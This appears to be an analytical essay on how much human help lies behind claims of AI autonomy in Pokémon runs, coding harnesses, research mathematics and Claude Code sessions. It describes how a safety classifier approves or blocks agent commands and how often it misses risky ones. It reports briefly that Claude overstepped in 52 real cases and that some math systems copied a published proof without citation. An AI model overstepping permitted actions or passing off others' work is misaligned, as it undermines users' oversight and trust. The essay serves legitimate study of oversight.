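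Zhang developed the harness while the model played. In April, when the model was stuck in a maze in a criminal gang's hideout, Zhang added a "pathfinder", a second copy of Gemini told to work out a route step by step. This got the player through. Zhang added another copy for the boulder puzzles near the end of the game.

In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), a page of answers for viewers, Zhang denies that this was cheating and says that the interventions were "never specific hints", except when he told the model that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, an analysis from the time, describes what looks like another exception. Zhang directly instructed the model to stay on one floor of the hideout and solve the maze, but it left the floor anyway.

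That instruction achieved nothing, but a log of hints would include it and leave out the pathfinder that solved the problem. The pathfinder contained no information about that particular maze, but it was the more important human help if the test is whether the model would have got through without it.

Zhang then started a new game with a fixed harness, and the model finished in 406.5 hours, half the time the first game took. *Gemini 2.5* calls this run "fully autonomous", which is accurate if it means that nobody stepped in during the run. But the second game used a later version of the model and began with the pathfinder, the boulder helper and weeks of other adjustments, all of which Zhang had made while watching the model struggle with the same game. With one run of each kind, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the model, the harness or luck. Luck could have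 a considerable effect. In the first game, for example, the model failed one difficult area because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed.

Zhang's rules also allowed for improving the harness and restarting if a limitation in the system left the model hopelessly stuck. Under this rule, any run that reaches the end has no interventions, no matter how many earlier runs needed them. But the only restart Zhang describes was to let Gemini start at the same time as a rival stream of Claude playing the game.

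Human players had also helped by writing about the game. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) found that leading models could recall nearly all the steps needed to finish the classic Pokémon games, but less than 30% of those in fan-made versions. An agent using Gemini 3.6 Flash passed several milestones in Pokémon Red but never left the starting town in the fan-made Pokémon Brown.

Comparisons with other runs are also difficult because people measure them in different units. Google counted hours, the contemporary analysis counted actions, and *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts game frames. In that benchmark's Pokémon Blue test, Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames to win the first badge, about four times the human record. That is roughly 45 minutes of play, excluding any time the game was paused while the model was thinking.

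### The same model in different harnesses

The Pokémon runs changed the model and the harness together, whereas Liu and Han changed the harness while keeping the model the same. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs with nothing changed to see how much results vary by chance.

On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. No harness was best overall, but there were large differences for some pairings of model and harness. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, on a set of 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

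OpenCode probably did poorly with Qwen3.8-27B because it didn't prompt the model to continue after cutting off a response. Each harness limits the length of a single response. When Claude Code cut the model off, which happened in 52 trials, it prompted the model to continue. OpenCode ended the trial instead, and 33 of the 34 trials that ended this way failed. Raising OpenCode's limit increased its successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials, which fits this explanation but isn't statistically significant. Claude Code's automatic prompt does what a user would do in an ordinary chat by typing "continue", which would count as human input.

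Other studies have found larger gaps between harnesses:

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Runs per pairing | Gap between best and worst harness, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | 7 | 3 | 1 to 3 | Up to 9 points on 445 tasks, 14 on the 45 hardest |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10.2, 10.2 and 24.3 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for one |

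Yao and colleagues ran each task once, so some of the smaller gaps they measured could be due to chance. Chance can't plausibly explain their 39.2-point gap, or the 24.3-point gap that Zheng and colleagues found after averaging three runs. The studies are easier to reconcile if most mature coding harnesses perform about equally well and a few pairings of model and harness perform very poorly. The 39.2-point gap comes from Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 25.9 in the Goose harness and 65.1 in OpenCode. OpenCode was the best harness for this model on one set of tasks and the worst on another, so even a result for a specific pairing may not carry over to different work.

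### Is a harness human help?

Developers can fairly argue that the harness is part of the system. People also wrote a driverless car's software, and nobody counts that as help with the driving. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, defines an agent as the model and harness together. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, reports scores for the two together, with good reason, since its scores for the same model typically varied by 8.6 points across five harnesses. This is the right way to count for someone buying a finished product. Claude Code's automatic "continue" comes with the product, so the customer doesn't have to type it.

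The reply is weaker when people credit the result to the model alone. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Both scores are correct, but a company that uses the model in its own harness can't assume it will get either one.

It also fails when someone changes the harness after watching the system fail at the task it later gets credit for. This happened with the pathfinder in Gemini's first game. The pathfinder was there from the start of the second game, so it counts as part of the system for the claim that this system can finish Pokémon Blue. A fair test of whether Gemini can find its way through long games in general would need a game that Zhang hadn't used to develop the harness. METR's separate practice tasks serve the same purpose.

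A model can also make changes to the harness. Zheng and colleagues used an automated method to improve a harness called GenericAgent, and its scores rose by 2.8 to 6.6 points depending on the model. They warn that the comparison was unfair because the method had learned from the same tasks used for the final score. No human tuned the harness, but the result still overstates how well it would do on new tasks. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the agent revises its own harness, starting from a minimal one. If this becomes common, harness tuning will account for less of the human help behind a benchmark score, though people still supplied the starting harness and the benchmark tasks.

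## How mathematicians check that a proof was produced by AI alone

Mathematicians can't tell from a proof's text whether an AI system worked without people, so they have to read a record of what people typed or run the system themselves. Human help can be as small as one sentence, such as a suggestion to borrow a method from a neighbouring field, and the finished proof may read the same with or without it.

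### Aletheia's claim and its three grades

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) makes a very strict claim of this kind. It reports that Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics, generated the mathematics of a research paper "without any human intervention". That paper calculates eigenweights, constants in arithmetic geometry that mathematicians had previously worked out only in some cases. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, a second checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

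People chose the problem. Google DeepMind had included one family of eigenweights, for which the answer was known, in an internal benchmark. Its models came closer and closer until one solved it, which prompted the team to ask Aletheia for the general answer. People also wrote the final paper, because the mathematicians involved believe that an author must be accountable for a paper's contents and that only humans can be.

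The word "any" therefore applies only to the period between the question and the answer. Choosing the question was a real contribution, because the team already knew that a model could solve a special case. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that successes are rare and that a good intuition for what AI can do may be important for finding them.

They propose three grades of autonomy, modelled loosely on the car industry's levels:

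| Grade | Who supplied the core mathematics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People, with minor help from AI | A paper whose authors replaced their own proof with an AI one they preferred |
| C, collaboration | Both, each in an essential way | Aletheia outlined a proof and two mathematicians worked it out |
| A, essentially autonomous | AI, without "essential human intervention" | The eigenweights paper |

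A second scale, from 0 to 4, grades how significant the result is. The eigenweights paper is rated A2, where 2 means good enough for a research journal.

The grades record how autonomous the AI was in one piece of work, whereas J3016's levels describe a system's design. But ruling out "essential" human intervention is a looser test than ruling out "any". Feng and colleagues also give grade A to several solutions in which people corrected minor inaccuracies, so the grade doesn't distinguish untouched proofs from corrected ones. Grade H can depend on whether the human authors could have done the AI's part themselves, which can't be determined from a log.

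### A filled-in interaction card

For more detail than a letter can give, Feng and colleagues propose a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which lists in order what people asked and what the AI returned. The card for the eigenweights paper is short. (The types in it are families of groups, unrelated to the grades.)

| Step | Who | What they contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Asked for the eigenweights for groups of Type A |
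| 2 | Aletheia | Fully correct solution, using methods such as Atiyah–Bott localization |
| 3 | Human | Asked for the eigenweights for Type C |
| 4 | Aletheia | Fully correct solution, adapting the same methods |
| 5 | Human | Asked for the eigenweights for Type D |
| 6 | Aletheia | Fully correct solution, adapting the same methods |

The card links to the raw prompts and outputs, so readers can check that the three requests contained no mathematical hints. By contrast, one card for a collaborative paper shows a person asking for a "meaningful, interesting generalization" of a result, Gemini proposing one with a loose argument for it, and people then extending the theorem and proving it rigorously.

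Cards leave out failures. For another paper, the mathematicians gave the same prompt to several models and found only Aletheia's answer useful, but they reported this in a footnote and not on the card. The eigenweights paper grew out of a wider benchmarking effort in which AI alone made no progress on most problems. The people making the claim also choose what the card includes. Publishing the raw prompts makes it harder to hide a hint, but readers still have to trust that there were no other conversations.

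### Who ran the systems in First Proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI on problems that people have solved but not published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues shared the first batch, ten questions from their own research, in *First Proof* (2026). Anyone could work on them by any method for a week before the answers came out. The organisers set no rules about human help and didn't grade the results.

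*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and they asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI disclosed these interventions, but because of them the entry can't show what the model would have done alone.

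In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers took over the testing. They accepted four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. Each harness had to be open source and call only publicly available models. For each system, the organisers started a new cloud machine, copied over the code and a file with the ten problems, and let it run for up to 24 hours. Each system had one attempt, with no further interaction. The organisers then collected the answers and logs, shut the machine down and published everything.

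| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of results | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Time allowed | One week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Human help during the run | No rules | None | None |
| First Proof's description of autonomy | "Not verified" | "Near-guaranteed" | "No human input" |
| Grading | Informal discussion | 2 or 3 expert referees per answer | 2 or 3 expert referees per answer |
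| Problems that at least one system solved | No official count | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

"Near-guaranteed" seems about right for the second batch. The models ran on their companies' servers, which the organisers couldn't inspect, but inserting a human answer would have required deliberate fraud.

People still made small decisions around the runs. The organisers tried to fix minor formatting errors that stopped an answer from compiling, which is human help after the run but not mathematical help. They got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 on a separate retry. ProofCouncil, one of the academic harnesses, produced no answer to the same problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, and the organisers left its entry blank.

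That blank affects the score. In the published decisions, ProofCouncil has six passes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness have five each, and Princeton's harness has one. But First Proof (2026), in its announcement of the third batch, says that ProofCouncil's nine correct answers were two more than before, which implies an earlier score of seven. Most likely, the later count includes Problem 6, which Abouzaid and colleagues had thought ProofCouncil would probably have solved.

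Seven of the ten problems in the second batch received at least one passing grade, but no single system solved seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against reading the combined figure as a 70% success rate. A pass could also mean "requires minor revisions", which allowed mathematical errors if a referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix them without another review. The system produced such an answer alone, but a person still had to correct it.

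Screening the problems made the test harder. Before the second batch, authors tried their candidate problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the final ten. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result. The scores therefore probably understate how often these models would succeed on unscreened problems.

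Nature described the second batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. A test could meet all three conditions and still let someone give the model the main idea, so it should also control human help.

### The third batch

First Proof ran its third batch between 2 and 5 October 2026. *Third Batch* (2026) describes the same basic design, with one attempt per question and no additional interaction. The problems had known solutions of up to 12 pages, compared with 8 in the second batch.

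| System | Main model or models | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The organisers also introduced negative scores, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined to answer five problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It solved 30% of all the problems and 60% of those it answered. Someone checking every answer by hand may care more about the second figure.

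GPT-6 Astra's seven correct answers, which cost $36 in total, are strong evidence of what a model can do with one prompt per problem and no help during the run. More computing and a purpose-built harness gave ProofCouncil two more correct answers, at a cost of $1,888. The rise from the second batch is harder to interpret because both the problems and the scoring changed, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches.

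Some of the systems used human ideas from the literature. Three of the five could search the web. In the second batch, three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof of a related result, and two of them didn't cite that proof. One copied parts of it line by line, including its labels. Mathematicians also build on published work, so this isn't human intervention in the usual sense. But it limits how much of the idea a reader should credit to the AI, and the referees would have treated it as plagiarism in a human submission.

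### How many problems stand behind a success

First Proof fixes its ten problems in advance and reports every result. An AI company can instead try thousands of problems and announce only the ones it solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Even if no human helped with any of these solutions, readers would not know how often the system succeeds alone.

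In December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave the AI agent Aletheia all 700 of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a public database then listed as open. They published this total, which readers need to calculate the agent's success rate.

| Stage | Problems | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Given to Aletheia | 700 | 100% |
| Aletheia returned an answer as possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
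| People judged the answer technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| The answer addressed what Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| The answer solved all or part of a problem for the first time | 4 | 0.6% |

All five rows describe the same week of runs. The paper also gives a success rate of 6.5%, which is the 13 meaningful answers divided by the 200 that people could definitively mark as right or wrong. This rate fairly measures how reliable Aletheia's answers were, but not how many open problems it could solve.

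Selecting the 13 took a lot of human work. Aletheia finished in a week, and a team of mathematicians then needed until 21 December to narrow the answers down for a smaller group of experts. These people didn't help find the proofs, but without them the four new solutions would have gone unrecognised among 208 other answers.

OpenAI released a much larger collection on 6 October 2026. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 papers fell into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

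With the denominator, a reader can work out a success rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and that another 27% were solved in special cases. So:

$$\frac{372}{4000} \approx 9.3\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.63 \times 372}{4000} \approx 5.9\%$$

The first figure counts any published progress, while the second counts only full solutions. Either would be a remarkable rate for open problems, but the 722 papers alone are not enough to determine them.

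The release gives less information about human help. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. A "single" prompt could be a bare statement of the problem or include a page of advice on how to attack it. The description also doesn't cover every result. One of the most striking papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and OpenAI says that this proof did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more computing, though it could also mean that people gave more guidance.

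OpenAI had disclosed less about ten results it announced in August. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had acknowledged failures on other major problems without saying how many there were or how much guidance the model had received. For another kind of check, the article cites Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said that a public Claude model had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Reproduction can't show how OpenAI got its results, but it makes human guidance seem less necessary. Alpöge works for a competitor, so an independent reproduction would be better evidence.

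Adamczewski and Bloom built a controlled version of this test. They used a fixed set of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and ran five models in the same published harness, with $300 per model for each problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Astra's rate is lower than OpenAI's 9.3%, but Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty, and a different model with a different budget produced the October papers. The smaller test has the advantage that readers know what every model received and how often it failed.

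### Two disputes over human guidance

Claims of autonomy can be hard to settle when outsiders haven't run the system. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used two AI systems on Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle turned it into a proof that a computer could check. There was some doubt about whether the systems had worked alone, but mathematicians following the problem came to accept that they had. Terence Tao, who set up a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, called the solution more or less autonomous, noting that it came after some feedback on an initial attempt.

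The feedback counts as help with the proof if it pointed out where the argument failed, but not if it only clarified which version of a loosely worded problem the person wanted solved. The computer check would have accepted the same proof from a person, so evidence of whether the AI had worked alone had to come from the exchange with it.

A dispute in biology shows how much harder this is without a full record. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. In CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team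 had shared with Claude.

Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to *The New York Times*' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Anthropic's reply addresses whether the Copenhagen work could have reached Claude or the biology team, but not how much people guided the search. The 950 agents worked for nearly 20,000 hours combined, and a person could have influenced all of that work with one instruction about which genes to examine. The complete instructions to the agents, with a record of any changes people made along the way, would be much better evidence about Mestre's suspicion than the number of agents or hours. The overlap is a reason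 to ask for those records, but it doesn't prove that people guided the search, because two groups can make the same discovery independently.

### Help with finding and help with checking

A referee who reads a finished proof and marks it correct hasn't helped to find it. The thirty referees for First Proof's third batch did this kind of work, and it shouldn't count as intervention. But checking becomes help as soon as someone gives the result to the system. If a referee spots a gap and someone asks the model to fill it, as happened with some of OpenAI's entries in the first batch, the model doesn't have to discover the gap itself.

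A proof assistant such as Lean can do the checking instead. It is a program that checks whether every step of a formally written proof follows from the rules of logic and accepted axioms. An agent can submit a proof to Lean, read the error message and try again hundreds of times without any person taking part. Aletheia's checker also works without people, but it is a language model that reads ordinary prose, and it is far less reliable. Of the 200 answers to Erdős problems that it accepted and people were able to grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed.

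A machine-checked proof settles whether the formal statement is true, however long or unreadable the proof is. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the problems in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof, so nobody has to search those proofs for a missing step.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because Lean would just as easily accept a proof based on a wrong reading of it. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct solutions to Erdős problems, 50 relied on a reading that Erdős hadn't intended. Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. The formal statement of OpenAI's zeta-function result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, while the paper is 199 pages.

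Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or credits earlier work. In the third batch, referees judged only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions to have adequate citations, even though seven were correct. A Lean proof contains no information about how many problems the company tried, who chose this one, or whether a mathematician suggested the key step. Lean would accept a formal proof that an AI wrote from a person's idea just as it would accept one that an AI found alone.

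## Run length, approvals and interruptions in coding agents

The developer of a coding agent often has logs of the prompts and the time of every action for millions of sessions. To measure autonomy from these logs, the developer has to decide when a stretch of work ends, which human actions count as intervention, and which percentile of a very uneven distribution to publish.

### How Anthropic times a turn

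A coding agent's turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks the user something, or is interrupted by the user. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns this way in interactive Claude Code sessions. For example, a developer might request a new login page at 10:00. If the agent asks which of two designs to use at 10:06, the developer answers at 10:20, and the agent finishes at 10:31, the first turn lasts 6 minutes and the second lasts 11. The 14 minutes of waiting aren't counted in either turn.

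Anthropic's list of events that end a turn doesn't include requests for permission. During the study, Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands and file changes, so one turn could apparently contain a dozen approvals and still count as a single stretch "without human intervention". If the measured time included waiting for approval, a user who was slow to respond would also have made the turn longer.

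The median turn lasted 45 seconds and barely changed for months, while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, to over 45 minutes, between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so a report on typical turns would have shown almost no growth.

Anthropic reasonably looked at the longest turns because they show the most ambitious uses of the product, but few users see one often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns. If the longest turns are spread evenly, about one session in 250 contains a turn from the top 0.1%.

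An extreme percentile also moves when the mix of users changes. If new users double the number of turns and none of their turns is long, the top 0.1% includes twice as many of the old turns, so the new 99.9th percentile equals the old 99.8th. The figure falls even though nobody has changed how they work. Something like this may have happened after mid-January, when the number of Claude Code users doubled in about a month and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic also suggests that people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks.

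### The same product in other logs

Two groups outside Anthropic have timed Claude Code using their own logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) used sessions that open-source developers had agreed to record publicly. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, used telemetry from Claude Code. Jellyfish sells software for measuring engineering teams.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Jellyfish Research |
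|---|---|---|---|
| Median turn | 45 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 minute |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes | 94 minutes |
| What ends a turn | Completion, a question or an interruption | The agent's response or an interruption | The next minute with human activity |

Jellyfish's formula works in whole minutes and adds one, so the shortest turn it can record is one minute, which is also the median. The formula also includes idle time. One of the long runs lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another was a scheduled job that checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing.

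In the data from Baumann and colleagues, a turn can continue after the agent uses its built-in tool to ask the user a question, so a 55-minute turn could include a human answer that would have split it in two under Anthropic's method. The median turn length stayed fairly level between January and September 2026 while the longest turns fluctuated, so there is no clear sign that the rapid growth of late 2025 continued. However, the developers in the data are early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own code.

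### Why a faster model has shorter turns

Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. Take a 45-minute turn in which the model spends 30 minutes generating output and 15 minutes waiting for tests. In fast mode, the same work takes

$$\frac{30}{2.5} + 15 = 27 \text{ minutes}$$

The turn takes 27 minutes instead of 45, but the user typed the same single prompt and the agent made the same edits. Human contact per task hasn't changed, while contact per hour has gone up by two-thirds because the next prompt comes sooner. Splitting the work among several subagents also shortens the turn, whereas a slow test suite lengthens it and makes the agent look more autonomous.

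Measures of task size, such as METR's time horizon, don't depend on how fast the agent runs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A language model estimated those times from the transcripts. But the figure describes what users requested, and one large request is enough for a user to be counted.

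OpenAI also adds up running time across each user's agents. By June 2026, its internal users at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent turns in a day by running agents in parallel. Six agents working ten hours each would total 60 hours. The result again depends heavily on the percentile chosen. Antoine Buteau's summary of the research gives 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee on 11 June and 71 hours for the 99th percentile.

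*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) finds that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. That is good evidence that people delegate more work, but it doesn't show how often they step in. A user could produce 60 hours of agent work by checking six agents every ten minutes or by leaving them alone all day.

### Four things a user does

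A user of a coding agent can approve an action, answer a question, interrupt the agent, or correct the work afterwards. The log records some of these acts more fully than others.

| Human act | Ends a turn under Anthropic's method? | What the agent's log can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Not listed as an ending | Whether the person read the request |
| Answering the agent's question | Yes, when the agent asks | Work the person did to find the answer |
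| Interrupting | Yes | Whether anything had gone wrong |
| Correcting the work afterwards | No, the turn is already over | Changes the person made by hand |

Corrections are probably the largest omission from measures of run length. An agent can finish a long turn without interruption and receive a complaint immediately afterwards. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The 46% is approximate because a language model did the labelling, and its labels matched human labels in only 79% of test cases.

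Users also correct work without telling the agent. In the *SWE-chat* data, users committed 59% of the code that agents produced and deleted about 30%. The researchers could measure this because the logging tool linked each session to the committed code. The conversation alone would not show that a developer had opened the file and rewritten it.

Even logged user actions are hard to classify. Jellyfish couldn't distinguish a user who stopped a run from one who added information. In the *SWE-chat* data, 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as Claude Code had finished a plan and was about to carry it out, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Many of those users may have been rejecting the plan, which is closer to refusing approval than to stopping work in progress.

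The findings also differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that agents asked questions in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues seem to have counted uses of the question tool, which would miss questions the agent wrote as ordinary text. Different users and later versions of the product could also explain some of the gap.

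### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In Anthropic's study, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced users.

These trends are compatible because a user who can refuse a bad command before it runs has little reason to interrupt later. Suppose a session has four turns of ten actions, about the average in Anthropic's later study, and three actions in each turn need permission. A new user who approves each of these by hand gives 12 approvals and interrupts 5% of turns, or 0.2 times per session. An experienced user with full automatic approval gives no approvals and interrupts 9% of turns, or 0.36 times per session. The experienced user therefore intervenes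 80% more often if we count only interruptions, but 97% less often if we also count approvals.

Experience may not be the only cause. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred loose supervision from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

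For its own staff, Anthropic reports human interventions per session, which is closer to an intervention rate. The average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate is encouraging, because a drop in interventions alone could mean that people had stopped paying attention. Counting by session is still a weakness, since splitting the same work into more sessions would also have lowered the average.

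Counting approvals is useful only if approvals involve some judgement, and often they don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users approve carelessly. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was not significantly different among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code.

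*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue rather than a settled preference. An approval that nobody read is still human help in a narrow sense, because the agent couldn't have continued without the click. But such approvals reflect how often the product requires them more than what the person contributed.

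### When software gives the approval

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, takes over most approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, searches, file reads and edits inside the project folder run without a classifier check. For most other actions, such as shell commands, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and decides whether the next action may run.

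When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries a safer approach. It may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

In the earlier example, the new user's 12 approvals per session would fall to zero or close to it, even with the same model doing the same work. Checking would continue, but a log of human actions would no longer record it. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, so they show no approvals either. A reader who sees "no approvals" therefore can't tell whether a classifier checked the risky commands or they went unchecked.

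Cursor, a competing coding tool, uses a similar system by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. The 7% covers only interruptions caused by blocked actions. Users could still redirect the agent or fix its code in any chat, so the other 93% may also have involved human help.

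Auto mode reduces the number of human acts regardless of how well its classifier checks commands. Whether the classifier checks them better than a person depends on how carefully the person reviews them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

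As with benchmark harnesses, people still do some of the work before the run. Anthropic wrote more than twenty default rules about what to block, and users can list the servers and code repositories they trust. If Claude Code reaches the limit on blocked actions while running without a user interface, it can't ask anyone for approval, so the process ends. A log of that run would contain no interventions, even though the job was unfinished.

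### Sixteen days without a person

Some developers try to remove people from the run entirely. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system built around Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers took 4,257 lemmas (intermediate mathematical results) from Iris, a framework for proving that programs work correctly, removed the human proofs, and kept the statements for Aria to prove. Aria proved every lemma in roughly 380 hours of model time, and "the only human action it required was starting it".

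The claim is much clearer than most because Kan and colleagues state what the one human act was. It's also easy to believe, since Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, checks each proof and nobody has to judge whether the agent has finished. When Coq rejected an attempt, the harness returned the error and the unproved goal to the agent, which could retry up to 30 times. Most lemmas needed no retry, and the average was 0.51 per lemma, or about 2,200 rejected attempts in all. If a person had copied those error messages into a chat window, the same run would have had about 2,200 interventions.

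The harness also prevented situations that would have required a person to step in. It blocked the agent from building the project itself, because a bad build could leave stray files that a human would need to clear. It stopped any proof step that ran for more than 300 seconds. The researchers seem to have known, perhaps from earlier attempts, what could halt an unattended run.

By Anthropic's measure, Aria would look far less impressive. The harness started a new non-interactive run of Claude Code for each attempt, so 4,257 first attempts and 2,200 retries share the 380 hours:

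$$\frac{380 \times 60 \text{ minutes}}{4{,}257 + 2{,}200} \approx 3.5 \text{ minutes per attempt}$$

The same project can therefore be counted as one run of 16 days or as thousands of turns averaging under four minutes. The 16-day figure better describes how long people stayed away, but it isn't quite calendar time, because it measures model time, which excludes the time Coq spent checking. Anthropic's published turn lengths wouldn't include Aria at all, since they cover only interactive sessions. In a later study with the same limit, Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, so the longest unattended work may be missing from the best-known figures.

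Aria's result also doesn't carry over easily to ordinary programming. A lemma is a complete specification, and Coq can check whether the agent has met it. A request for a better login page leaves many details unspecified, so the agent may have to ask the user about them.

### Whether asking should lower the score

Anthropic writes that Claude "limits its own autonomy" when it stops to consult the user, but that asking is also, in a sense, a form of agency. For a user who leaves the agent running overnight, a question reduces autonomy because the work waits until morning. The exchange is also human help during the run, so a complete record has to include it.

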